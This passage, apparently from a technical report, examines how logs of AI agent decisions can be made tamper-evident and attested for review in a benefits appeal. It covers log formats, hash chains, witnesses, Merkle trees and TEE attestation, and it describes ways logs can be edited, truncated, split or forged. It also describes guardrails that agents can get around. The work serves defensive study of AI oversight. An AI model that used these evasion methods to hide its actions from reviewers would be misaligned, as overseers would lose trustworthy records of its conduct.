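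Other projects may be closer to this design than Figuera's comparison suggests. Figuera compares seven projects and concludes that the receiving service signs in none of them, but also describes one of them, Signet, as having a server that signs its responses with its own key.

### Proposed formats for agent logs

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an individual proposal, last revised on 19 August 2026. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Submitting a draft doesn't make it a standard, and a draft expires after at most six months unless somebody updates it.

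Sharif distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own records, from independent recording by a gateway, a companion process or an outside monitor. The format allows self-recording for agents whose identity no authority has confirmed and recommends independent recording for all others. The first record of a session should state which method applies, and a reviewer should check this before relying on the rest of the log. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records, but this argument is weaker when the gateway belongs to the agency whose refusal is under appeal.

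The format requires the log to hold hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. That limits the harm if the log leaks, although hashing alone doesn't hide a one-word output such as "refused". The agency has to keep the content in a separate system, because without that content the reviewer can't see what the agent was given. The format also makes the model's name optional and has no field for the seed.

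*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the content. Its format can hold the messages, each tool's input and output, and any written reasoning that the provider makes available. Each record must name the model and its provider. A reviewer could read exactly what the storage service returned, which makes this format much more useful for the payslips. It is less well suited to benefits cases in other ways. For example, times are optional for individual entries, and many of the fields concern program code.

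The recorder signs the conversation at the end or at set checkpoints. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signature can't reveal changes made to the conversation before it was signed. Sharif's distinction between self-recording and independent recording therefore matters for this format too, although the format doesn't require the record to name the recording tool.

This draft expired on 29 August 2026. The IETF's July meeting slides, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, had presented it with a way to carry its records inside vCon, an existing format for conversations. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to set up an IETF working group on common audit records for agents, but the request's page lists it as declined from 6 July. An operator who adopts either format now may have to convert its logs later.

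The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are further along with a more general document, numbered 24970. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows the recorder to be inside or outside the AI system. Organisations choose which events to log according to risk. The system's technical documentation must give the reasons for the choice, the accuracy of the timestamps, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. Two agencies could follow these rules and still record different events, so a reviewer should ask for the documentation along with the log. The documentation may explain why a type of event is absent.

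Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. Neither it nor the related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was finished then. In December the directory StandICT still listed ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, as a final draft, while *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026". An agency that claims to follow the standard should state which text it used. Sharif also claims that the draft supports ISO/IEC 24970, but describes the standard as a 2023 one on the life cycle of AI systems, so an operator shouldn't rely on that claim.

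### Which record confirms that the agent received the payslips

Suppose the agent refused the claim and wrote in its summary, "I read the payslips." Copying that statement into a signed log would not make it more reliable, because the signature would only show that the agent had written it.

The storage service's access log is much better evidence. Suppose it shows that the agent's account downloaded three files at 10:14:03, and that their hashes match those of the payslips the claimant uploaded. The reviewer should check that the entry records a download, not just a listing of file names. She should also check that only the agent used that account, because a backup program with the same login could have left an identical entry. If both are true, the service delivered the payslips to the agent's system six seconds before the refusal.

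The agent's software may still have cut the files short before passing them to the model. The access log would look the same either way, so the reviewer also needs the recorded input to the model, which shows whether the model received all three payslips.

Neither record shows that the model used the payslips. It may have taken the claimant's income from the claim form instead. The reviewer could test this by running the case again with different figures on the payslips, if the agency had kept everything needed to repeat the run.

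## Making changes and gaps in a log detectable

An agency can keep a full log and later give a tribunal an altered one, because a log is an ordinary file that whoever administers the machine can edit. Hash chains, signatures and outside witnesses make such edits detectable, but each works only against certain people, and none of them reveals an event that nobody recorded.

### A chain of four records

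A hash chain ties every record to the ones before it. Imagine that the claimant's case had produced only four records:

1. The agent opened the claim form.
2. It requested the payslips, and the storage service returned an error.
3. It looked up the income limit.
4. It refused the claim.

With each record, the recorder stores a fingerprint, h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i−1) is the previous record's fingerprint. The first record has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed value. In *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, it is 64 zeros. The chain is then:

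- h(1) = H(h(0), record 1)
- h(2) = H(h(1), record 2)
- h(3) = H(h(2), record 3)
- h(4) = H(h(3), record 4)

The last fingerprint, h(4), is the head of the chain, and it depends on all four records.

Suppose somebody changes record 2 to show that the storage service returned three files. A reviewer then checks each record against the stored fingerprints. Record 1 passes, but record 2 fails because the altered text no longer produces the stored h(2). Records 3 and 4 still pass because neither they nor the fingerprints they depend on have changed. If the editor also replaces h(2), record 2 passes and record 3 fails. Replacing h(3) moves the failure to record 4, and replacing h(4) makes every check pass. The new head differs from the old one, but the reviewer can notice that only if somebody other than the editor kept the old one.

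Deleting a record is no harder. The agency can remove record 2, recompute the fingerprints of the two records after it, and hand over a valid chain of three. Removing the last record requires no recomputing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that any chain cut short is still valid.

A chain that only the agency holds can expose accidental damage, or an edit by someone who couldn't recompute the rest of the chain, but not an edit by the agency, which can change the log and seal it again. Readers of the launch announcement for halo-record, brian_kuan's *Show HN* post, raised this problem with the project, whose page claims that "a self-held chain proves integrity".

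A chain also protects only what the recorder put into it. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a tool that records what coding agents ask permission to do. One of its components joined the parts of a command into a single line before hashing. A command with the one argument "a b" therefore left the same record and hash as a command with the two arguments "a" and "b", so no later check could tell them apart. The two commands printed different text when Zhou ran them.

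### Keys that the recorder erases

Signing each record helps reveal changes if whoever alters the log doesn't have the key. But an intruder who takes over the machine that creates the records will probably find the key there.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to protect the entries made before such a break-in with little computation. The general idea, now known as forward security, is to keep replacing the key. The recorder seals record 1 with key 1, computes key 2 by hashing key 1, and erases key 1. It repeats this for every later record. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after record 100 finds key 101 and can't work out key 40. The intruder can forge anything from record 101 onwards but can't reseal an altered record 40. A trusted party that kept a copy of key 1 can compute all the later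 keys and check every seal. In this simple version the checker could also forge records, but other versions prevent this by using signatures.

The intruder might instead delete records 91 to 100. Key 91 no longer exists, so the intruder cannot write a substitute for record 91, but a log that ends at record 90 looks like the log of a machine that stopped working. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* defines a secure logging scheme as one that, among other things, detects cut-off logs.

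Forward security works only if the machine was running correctly until the break-in. It protects the agency against an intruder much better than it protects the claimant against the agency, which could have copied key 1 on the first day.

### Timestamps and witnesses

A timestamping authority is an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. If the agency sends it h(4) on the day of the refusal, the reply proves that a chain with that head existed by then, and a chain edited in June won't match it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, adds such a timestamp to each session. The paper traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

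However, a timestamp doesn't prove that the chain was the only one. The agency could prepare an honest chain and a doctored one in March, have both stamped, and choose between them when an appeal arrives.

A witness makes this harder by keeping a single history for each log. At regular intervals, it stores the number of records and the head of the chain, together called a checkpoint. With halo-record, the witness receives nothing else, so the claimants' data stay with the agency. The reviewer gets the old head from the witness instead of the agency.

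Zhou tested an outside checkpoint taken at entry 400 of a 600-entry log. Zhou cut the log to 550 entries and, separately, to 350, and both shortened logs passed the tool's own check. The checkpoint exposed the cut to 350, because a log of 350 entries can't contain the 400 that the checkpoint covers. It didn't expose the cut to 550, which removed only entries written after the checkpoint. A checkpoint takes up about 191 bytes, so there is little reason not to take them often. The benefits agency writes about 2,850 records a day on average, and with daily checkpoints, all of them could disappear undetected before the next checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the number falls to about 119.

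The schedule only helps if the agency keeps to it. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, argued in the launch thread that a customer would notice a missed checkpoint because the gap is visible. That is true if somebody has agreed to watch for gaps.

The witness also has to be independent. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a vendor's own witness proves nothing to the vendor's customer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that if an operator itself hosts a log that accepts only new entries, the operator still has to be trusted. The main obstacle may be finding someone to run an independent witness. One reader of the launch thread complained that no well-known organisation was hosting one for halo-record, and Kuan agreed. He hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness.

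### Different logs for different readers

The agency could also keep two logs at once, which is called a split view. It might give its auditor a log that contains the failed request for the payslips and give the tribunal one that doesn't. Each log is a valid chain with the agency's signature, so neither reader has any reason to suspect it.

If the agency gives the auditor and the tribunal different logs, they can expose this by comparing what they received. Two different heads for the same number of records, both signed by the agency, prove that it signed two histories, though not which one is true.

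Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a system around this comparison. They assume that the log's operator is dishonest from the start. Anyone who adds an event gets a signed head in return and must send it to the auditors at once, before the operator can persuade that person to help hide the event. At least one auditor must check each head, and at least one must be incorruptible.

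Readers can also insist that several witnesses sign each head. In transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025), a witness verifies that the log has only grown since its last checkpoint before signing. If a reader requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. To get both signed, the agency would have to corrupt a witness or make it lose its record of what it had signed.

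### Merkle trees

Witnesses need a quick way to check that today's log extends yesterday's. With a hash chain, they have to process every record in between. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million could take an 800-megabyte extract from a hash chain. Their own system, which uses a type of Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. For the claimant's four records, the recorder computes:

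- one hash for each record: a, b, c and d
- one hash for each pair: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d)
- the root: R = H(p, q)

Changing record 2 changes b, which changes p, which changes R. The root therefore serves the same purpose as the head of a chain, and the agency signs it and sends it to the witnesses in the same way. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines one widely used version of the tree. It requires one byte in front of a record before hashing and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

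An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. To prove that record 2 is there without showing the other three records, the agency gives the tribunal record 2 and two hashes, a and q. The tribunal hashes the record to get b, combines it with a to get p, and combines p with q to get a root. If this root equals the one that the witness stored, record 2 was in the log in exactly that form.

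A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four records to seven. The root of the new tree is H(R, s), where R is the old root and s summarises the three new records. A tribunal that already has R needs only s to compute H(R, s) and compare the result with the new root. If the agency had altered record 2, the two wouldn't match. Other sizes need a few more hashes. Going from three records to seven takes four, because the third record is now paired with the fourth.

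These proofs stay small because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. The agency's 40,000 decisions a year, with 26 records each, produce 1,040,000 records. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 records, so an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. With a plain chain, the tribunal would need the hashes of half the year's records on average, or about 17 megabytes.

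An inclusion proof doesn't rule out other records about the same claimant. The agency could prove that 26 records are in the log without disclosing that it also contains a 27th. Crosby and Wallach address this by adding labels to the tree that describe the events in each branch. If the labels were claim numbers, the agency could prove that it had handed over every logged record for one claim. The labels also let an operator prove that it deleted only the old events it was supposed to, which is relevant to the later question of how to erase personal data from permanent logs.

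### What Certificate Transparency caught and missed

Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, checks the certificates that protect websites. A certificate is a signed statement, issued by a company called a certificate authority, that a certain key belongs to a certain site. The system was a response to a 2011 attack in which intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Several independent organisations now run public Merkle-tree logs of certificates, which anyone can search. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs.

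The system makes false certificates visible but doesn't prevent them, so it depends heavily on somebody checking the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts that between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without its permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. People eventually discovered the certificates because they were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them.

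Cloudflare runs public logs and sells a service that monitors such logs, but it admits that "we failed three times". Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numeric addresses. They were also so poorly filtered that its staff couldn't keep up, so it hadn't turned them on for all its own domains. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it calls the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use this address don't, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked for any program that trusted Fina.

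Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade the checks by showing different people inconsistent versions, known as a split view, and that users therefore have to trust each log. A formal analysis, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), found that participants can identify such a log by sharing what they received, but that a misbehaving log could still keep an entry from the party monitoring it. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, lists the same attack among Certificate Transparency's current flaws. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) describes a successor, still in development, that builds public logging into the certificate. In a mailing-list discussion of the design, *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, one contributor explains that each organisation copying the log would be locked to one version of it, so any version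 with enough copies to be accepted would also be open to inspection.

The benefits agency could borrow the browsers' rule by having its payment system refuse any instruction to stop a benefit unless it came with proof that the log had accepted a matching entry. The agent could then no longer stop a payment without leaving a record. Someone would still have to read the log, and a claimant is far less able to do that than Cloudflare was. *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, in which witnesses countersign each agent's log, but it is only an individual Internet-Draft.

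### Measured costs and attack tests

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built all these layers for agents and measured them one at a time. Their recorder chains the events, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and publishes the tree's 32-byte root on a public blockchain. The blockchain is the witness, and it also exposes split views because everyone can read the same entry. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and counted how often the checks detected the changes.

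| Attack | Plain log | With a hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing an alternative history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the very last event, which has no later event to check it against. The top three rows overstate the protection from the chain and the tree because they assume an attacker who changes an event but leaves the stored hashes alone. A dishonest agency would recompute them. The bottom row is the relevant one for an appeal. In that test, a second recorder wrote a different history with valid hashes of its own, and nothing kept on the operator's side could be used to detect it.

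The full system used a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For the agency's 1.04 million records a year, that comes to about 50 seconds of computing and 532 megabytes. Publishing the roots would cost the agency about $24 a year ($2.30 per 100,000 events) on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about $71,600 a year on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures could change a lot. At the agency's average rate, 100 records take about 50 minutes to accumulate, and an intruder could rewrite them during that time.

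A benefits agency probably doesn't need a blockchain, because it can agree on a witness with the tribunal before the first appeal. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that publishing on a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. For parties that have, they suggest that a timestamping authority or a shared log may be simpler and cheaper, although they didn't test either.

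### Events that nobody wrote down

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Kuan warns on halo-record's project page that an operator can delete the records of an embarrassing day and recompute the hashes, or leave an action unrecorded, and the chain will still pass every check.

The page then presents a witness as the solution, and the software has a command that gives a "completeness verdict", which overstates what a witness can show. A witness that recorded 500 entries on Tuesday can expose an operator who later shows 480, but it can't detect that a 501st entry should have been logged and wasn't. Zhao and colleagues proved that sealing a log can't show it to be complete, and their proof also covers these checkpoints, because they are made only from the entries that the operator submits.

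Records can go missing without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the program rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this reason, or one similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the program.

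Sequence numbers can reveal some gaps. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* describes signed, numbered receipts with a marker at the end of the series. If receipts 0 and 2 are present, the check reports that 1 is missing, and the end marker shows whether someone has removed receipts from the end. This method detects a discarded record only if the record was numbered before it was discarded. If SWE-agent had numbered its records as it wrote them, the sequence would have had no gaps, because rejected replies would never have received numbers. If a gateway had numbered each message on arrival, before the agent's software decided what to keep, each rejected reply would have left a gap.

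A log with no records between two and five in the morning may mean that the agent was idle or that the recorder was down. If the recorder writes an entry every ten minutes even when nothing has happened, a three-hour gap can only mean that the recorder stopped or that somebody removed the entries. These empty entries would add about 52,600 entries a year to the agency's log, or 5%. They would reveal a crashed recorder, but not one that keeps writing empty entries while failing to record the lookup of a fraud flag.

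To check whether a log is complete, the reviewer needs another system's records. The simplest test compares totals. If the storage service counts 120,000 downloads in a year and the agent's log has 119,988, at least 12 are missing from the log. But totals can match even when the log is wrong, because an invented entry offsets a missing one. It is better to match individual entries in both directions, from the log to the service's records and from those records to the log, as financial auditors do.

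Dai and colleagues tested this by comparing the agent's record with a second record of the messages that passed between the agent's software and the model. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test with 115 altered records, panels of three people who had only the agent's record noticed 37% of the alterations by majority vote. In runs with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's stored copies of the messages matched the second record exactly, so a provider's files might serve the same purpose if the operator can get them.

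When a log doesn't match another record, the reviewer still has to find out why. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway sent four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The reviewer can't blame the agent until some other record shows who sent the email.

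Some events have no second record. For example, if the agent reads a fraud flag from a file on the agency's own machine, no outside service records it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest routing every tool call through a gateway on hardware that can prove which software it loaded. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running the published recorder, rather than trust the agency that nobody had switched the recording off.

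## Hardware attestation: evidence of which software and model ran

The agency can already buy or rent hardware for such a gateway. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and usually encrypts the memory it uses. Engineers often call the isolated area an enclave. The machine's administrator can switch the program off, but isn't supposed to be able to read or change it while it runs. Intel sells this feature as SGX and TDX, AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and Amazon's cloud has its own version, Nitro Enclaves.

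An attestation is a signed statement of which software the hardware loaded. The agency doesn't hold the signing key, so an attestation is better evidence of which system ran than a version number in the agency's own log.

### From loading the software to checking the signature

Suppose the tribunal wants to confirm that the agency's gateway is running the published recorder, and not a version that skips some entries. The check goes roughly like this:

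1. The processor hashes the recorder as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The tribunal sends the gateway a random number that it has never used before.
3. The recorder copies the number into a free field of the statement.
4. The hardware adds the measurement and signs the statement with a key that the hardware's maker has certified.
5. The tribunal checks the signature, the maker's certificates and the random number.
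6. It compares the measurement with the reference value for the published recorder.

Without the random number, the agency could replace the recorder and go on presenting an old statement about the previous one.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain of signatures on an Intel machine. A small Intel program creates the key that signs the statement. A second Intel program signs that key with another key, which it derives from the processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key. The tribunal can check the whole chain if it has Intel's public certificate. The statement also includes the security version of Intel's protective software, so the tribunal can reject a machine with known flaws.

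The comparison in step 6 can be the hardest part. The tribunal, or somebody it trusts, should be able to build the recorder from its source code and get the same measurement. This requires all of the code to be public and the build tools to produce an identical file every time. If a component is closed, its measurement shows whether it has changed, but not what it does. Rezabek and colleagues mention a layer of Microsoft's Azure cloud that runs beneath customers' programs and was not open source until Microsoft replaced it.

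The agency refused the claim in March, but a statement signed in response to a random number sent in June only shows what was running in June. The reviewer needs statements signed in March. An outside witness could issue a new random number every hour for the agency's software to include in its statements, and a timestamping authority could stamp each statement as soon as it is signed. If a statement contains the witness's number for 10:00 on 12 March and has a timestamp of 10:20, the hardware must have signed it between those two times.

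### Tying one decision to a model and an input

The measurement of a program doesn't normally cover the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had to load the weights into the enclave after it had started, because including them in the software image would have used too much memory.

The program therefore has to supply the missing links itself. It hashes the weights as it loads them, the full input before the model runs, and the output before anyone else receives it. It then puts a combined hash into the free field of the statement:

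d = H(n, H(M), H(x), H(r))

Here n is the random number, M the weights, x the input and r the output. The tribunal recomputes d from the published hash of the model and the agency's stored input and output, then compares the result with the signed value.

The hardware signs whatever the program puts in that field, so these links are only as reliable as the program. Somebody has to read the published code and confirm that it hashes the weights it actually uses.

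Omitting the input from the signed data can undermine the evidence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat version of its system in which the signed data include the agent's response but not the user's question. If the benefits agency used that version, a reviewer couldn't tell from the signed data which claimant's case a "refused" came from.

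The agency could also give the program incomplete payslips, and the attestation would still be valid for them. One remedy is for the measured program to fetch the payslips itself from the storage service, over an encrypted connection that the agency can't tamper with. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that this guarantees where the data came from, but not that the data are correct.

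### From a benchmark score to a single answer

Schnabl and colleagues designed a complete chain of this kind. It lets a user check that the model answering her is the one an auditor tested, even if the provider won't show the auditor the model's weights. Each of the design's three protocols begins when the enclave starts, creates a new encryption key, and publishes an attestation that covers the key. Anyone who accepts the attestation can then encrypt files that only this enclave can open.

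The first protocol prepares the model. The provider sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, which makes a compressed version that needs less memory. The enclave hashes both versions and publishes an attestation linking them.

In the second protocol, the provider sends the compressed model and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, another isolated area, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the score with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

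The third protocol handles ordinary use. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. When the provider loads the model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the attested one. The user then sends an encrypted prompt, and the enclave returns the answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A claimant's lawyer could keep that attestation to show a court which model had answered.

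The published protocols aren't ready to implement as written. Schnabl and colleagues say they left out protection against the reuse of old attestations. Their text describes the score as covered, but in the audit pseudocode the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, so the score could be altered if an engineer followed the pseudocode exactly. The link between the full model and its compressed version also proves only that one came from the other. The two can answer the same question differently, so a provider that tests the compressed model and deploys the full one has attested evidence about a slightly different system.

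The researchers tested their design on Nitro Enclaves by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. The GPU ran the model uncompressed.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
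|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Running the compressed model in the enclave made little difference to the quality of its answers. The main drawbacks came from giving up the GPU. At the paper's prices, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

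The cost to the benefits agency would still be modest. If the model wrote 300 tokens for each of 40,000 claims, the enclave would cost about $700 a year and the GPU about $14. The enclave would take nearly three minutes to write each decision, which is tolerable for a benefits claim. Accuracy is a more serious problem, because the agency would have to use a small, compressed model that gets almost half of the benchmark's questions wrong.

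GPUs with confidential computing remove most of this difficulty. They extend the protection of the processor's TEE to the GPU, which produces its own attestation. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured an overhead of under 7% for typical queries to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, which takes a smaller share of the total time when a larger model requires more computation. Schnabl and colleagues had expected an overhead of about fivefold with such GPUs, which now looks far too high.

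### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct," as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) puts it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) says that attestation can't rule out flaws or backdoors, and recommends publishing the software so that outsiders can look for them.

Jin and colleagues wanted a company that runs an AI agent to be able to prove that it had applied a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions or answers against safety rules. They put a public guardrail in a Nitro enclave and had the hardware measure it. The company's private agent enters the enclave afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover it, but all its inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail.

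The researchers tested the proof by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100, and the checks caught every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger rented machine, which would cost about $1,680 a year instead of $91 if it ran continuously.

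But one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. Every unsafe answer it let through could have carried a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A dishonest company could get even more unsafe answers through, because the guardrail's code is public and the company can practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

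The measurement also doesn't cover the agent, which enters the enclave afterward. If the enclave let the agent run commands, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the company supply only prompts, which can't run as programs. That would be safer, but prompts still affect decisions. A prompt could contain the agency's rule for counting bonuses, and the agency could change that rule in April without changing the measurement unless the measured program hashes its standing instructions.

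Much of the computation in this experiment also ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and Llama Guard ran on another company's servers. The enclave could at most prove that its program had contacted the genuine services and received certain replies. Jin and colleagues leave the person checking the proof to decide whether to trust those services.

An attestation of one run also does not show that there were no others. Since a model's output is partly random, the agency could run a borderline claim five times and submit only the run that ended in a refusal, with a genuine attestation. To prevent this, the program would have to register every run in an outside log before releasing the answer. An attested gateway has a similar limit, since some of the agent's traffic could bypass it.

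### Where attestation is available

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented large service of this kind. It handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the company records the measurement of every software release in a public log that only accepts additions. A device encrypts its request so that only servers with a measurement from the log can read it. If Apple installed an unlisted version on a server, devices would refuse to send data there.

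Apple also promises to publish the software images within 90 days of the log entry or once a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. Outsiders may have to wait up to three months to inspect a version already in use, although its measurement is fixed from the start. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release, and running it on a Mac.

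Apple's design is meant to show users that nobody can keep or read their data, rather than to support a review of past decisions. The servers therefore delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging. A benefits agency that copied this design could prove which software it used in March but would have no record of what the model received. To allow a review, it would have to save the input, the output and the attestation somewhere else when it made each decision.

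In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as its Blackwell chips, and Intel processors with TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's keys shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

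Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. An outside auditor reviewed the design for the first release, and Google planned to add further attestation mechanisms later. The review can be valuable, but it covers the design at the time of the review and doesn't give the user a signed statement about the server that handled her request.

An agency that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface shouldn't assume it can get attestations, because providers may use TEEs without offering customers this evidence. Jin and colleagues, for instance, cite a 2025 Anthropic report on confidential inference among projects that use TEEs to keep inputs, training data and weights secret. Secrecy alone doesn't show a customer which model answered. Before signing a contract, the agency should ask whether each reply comes with an attestation that covers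 the model's hash, the input and the output. If it doesn't, the model name in the reply is only the provider's claim.

The agency could instead run an open model on rented hardware and collect the attestations itself. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists suitable products from Intel, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. AI-specific tools were less mature, and as of August 2025 RAND advised against using one of them, Mithril Security's AICert, in production.

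### Forged attestations

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine attestation on Intel and AMD hardware. In all three, the attacker needs physical access to a server to install a small device. Researchers had earlier estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, which made the risk easy to dismiss.

The new devices are far cheaper. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the WireTap device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that the Battering RAM device lets an attacker read and change memory that SGX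 is supposed to protect, and that both attacks can expose attestation keys.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory. The third attack worked on current machines, also for under $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took the certified key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestations for any software, even when it ran without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check for a protected GPU while running their work on an unprotected one.

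With a key like that, the agency could use one model to refuse a claim and produce an attestation naming another. The signature would be genuine, so the tribunal would find nothing wrong with it. If the tribunal accepts statements from any certified Intel processor, the key could come from any compromised one, not just the one that made the decision. An outside timestamp would still stop the agency from backdating a statement, but not from forging one at the time of the decision.

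The chip makers don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, and that it wouldn't list the attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities. But it pointed to an extra protection in newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's later statement, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that position unchanged. AMD's statement, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announced no fixes, for the same reason.

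Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix current processors with an update to their built-in code. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) agrees that a lasting fix requires new hardware but considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

### When the party under review owns the machine

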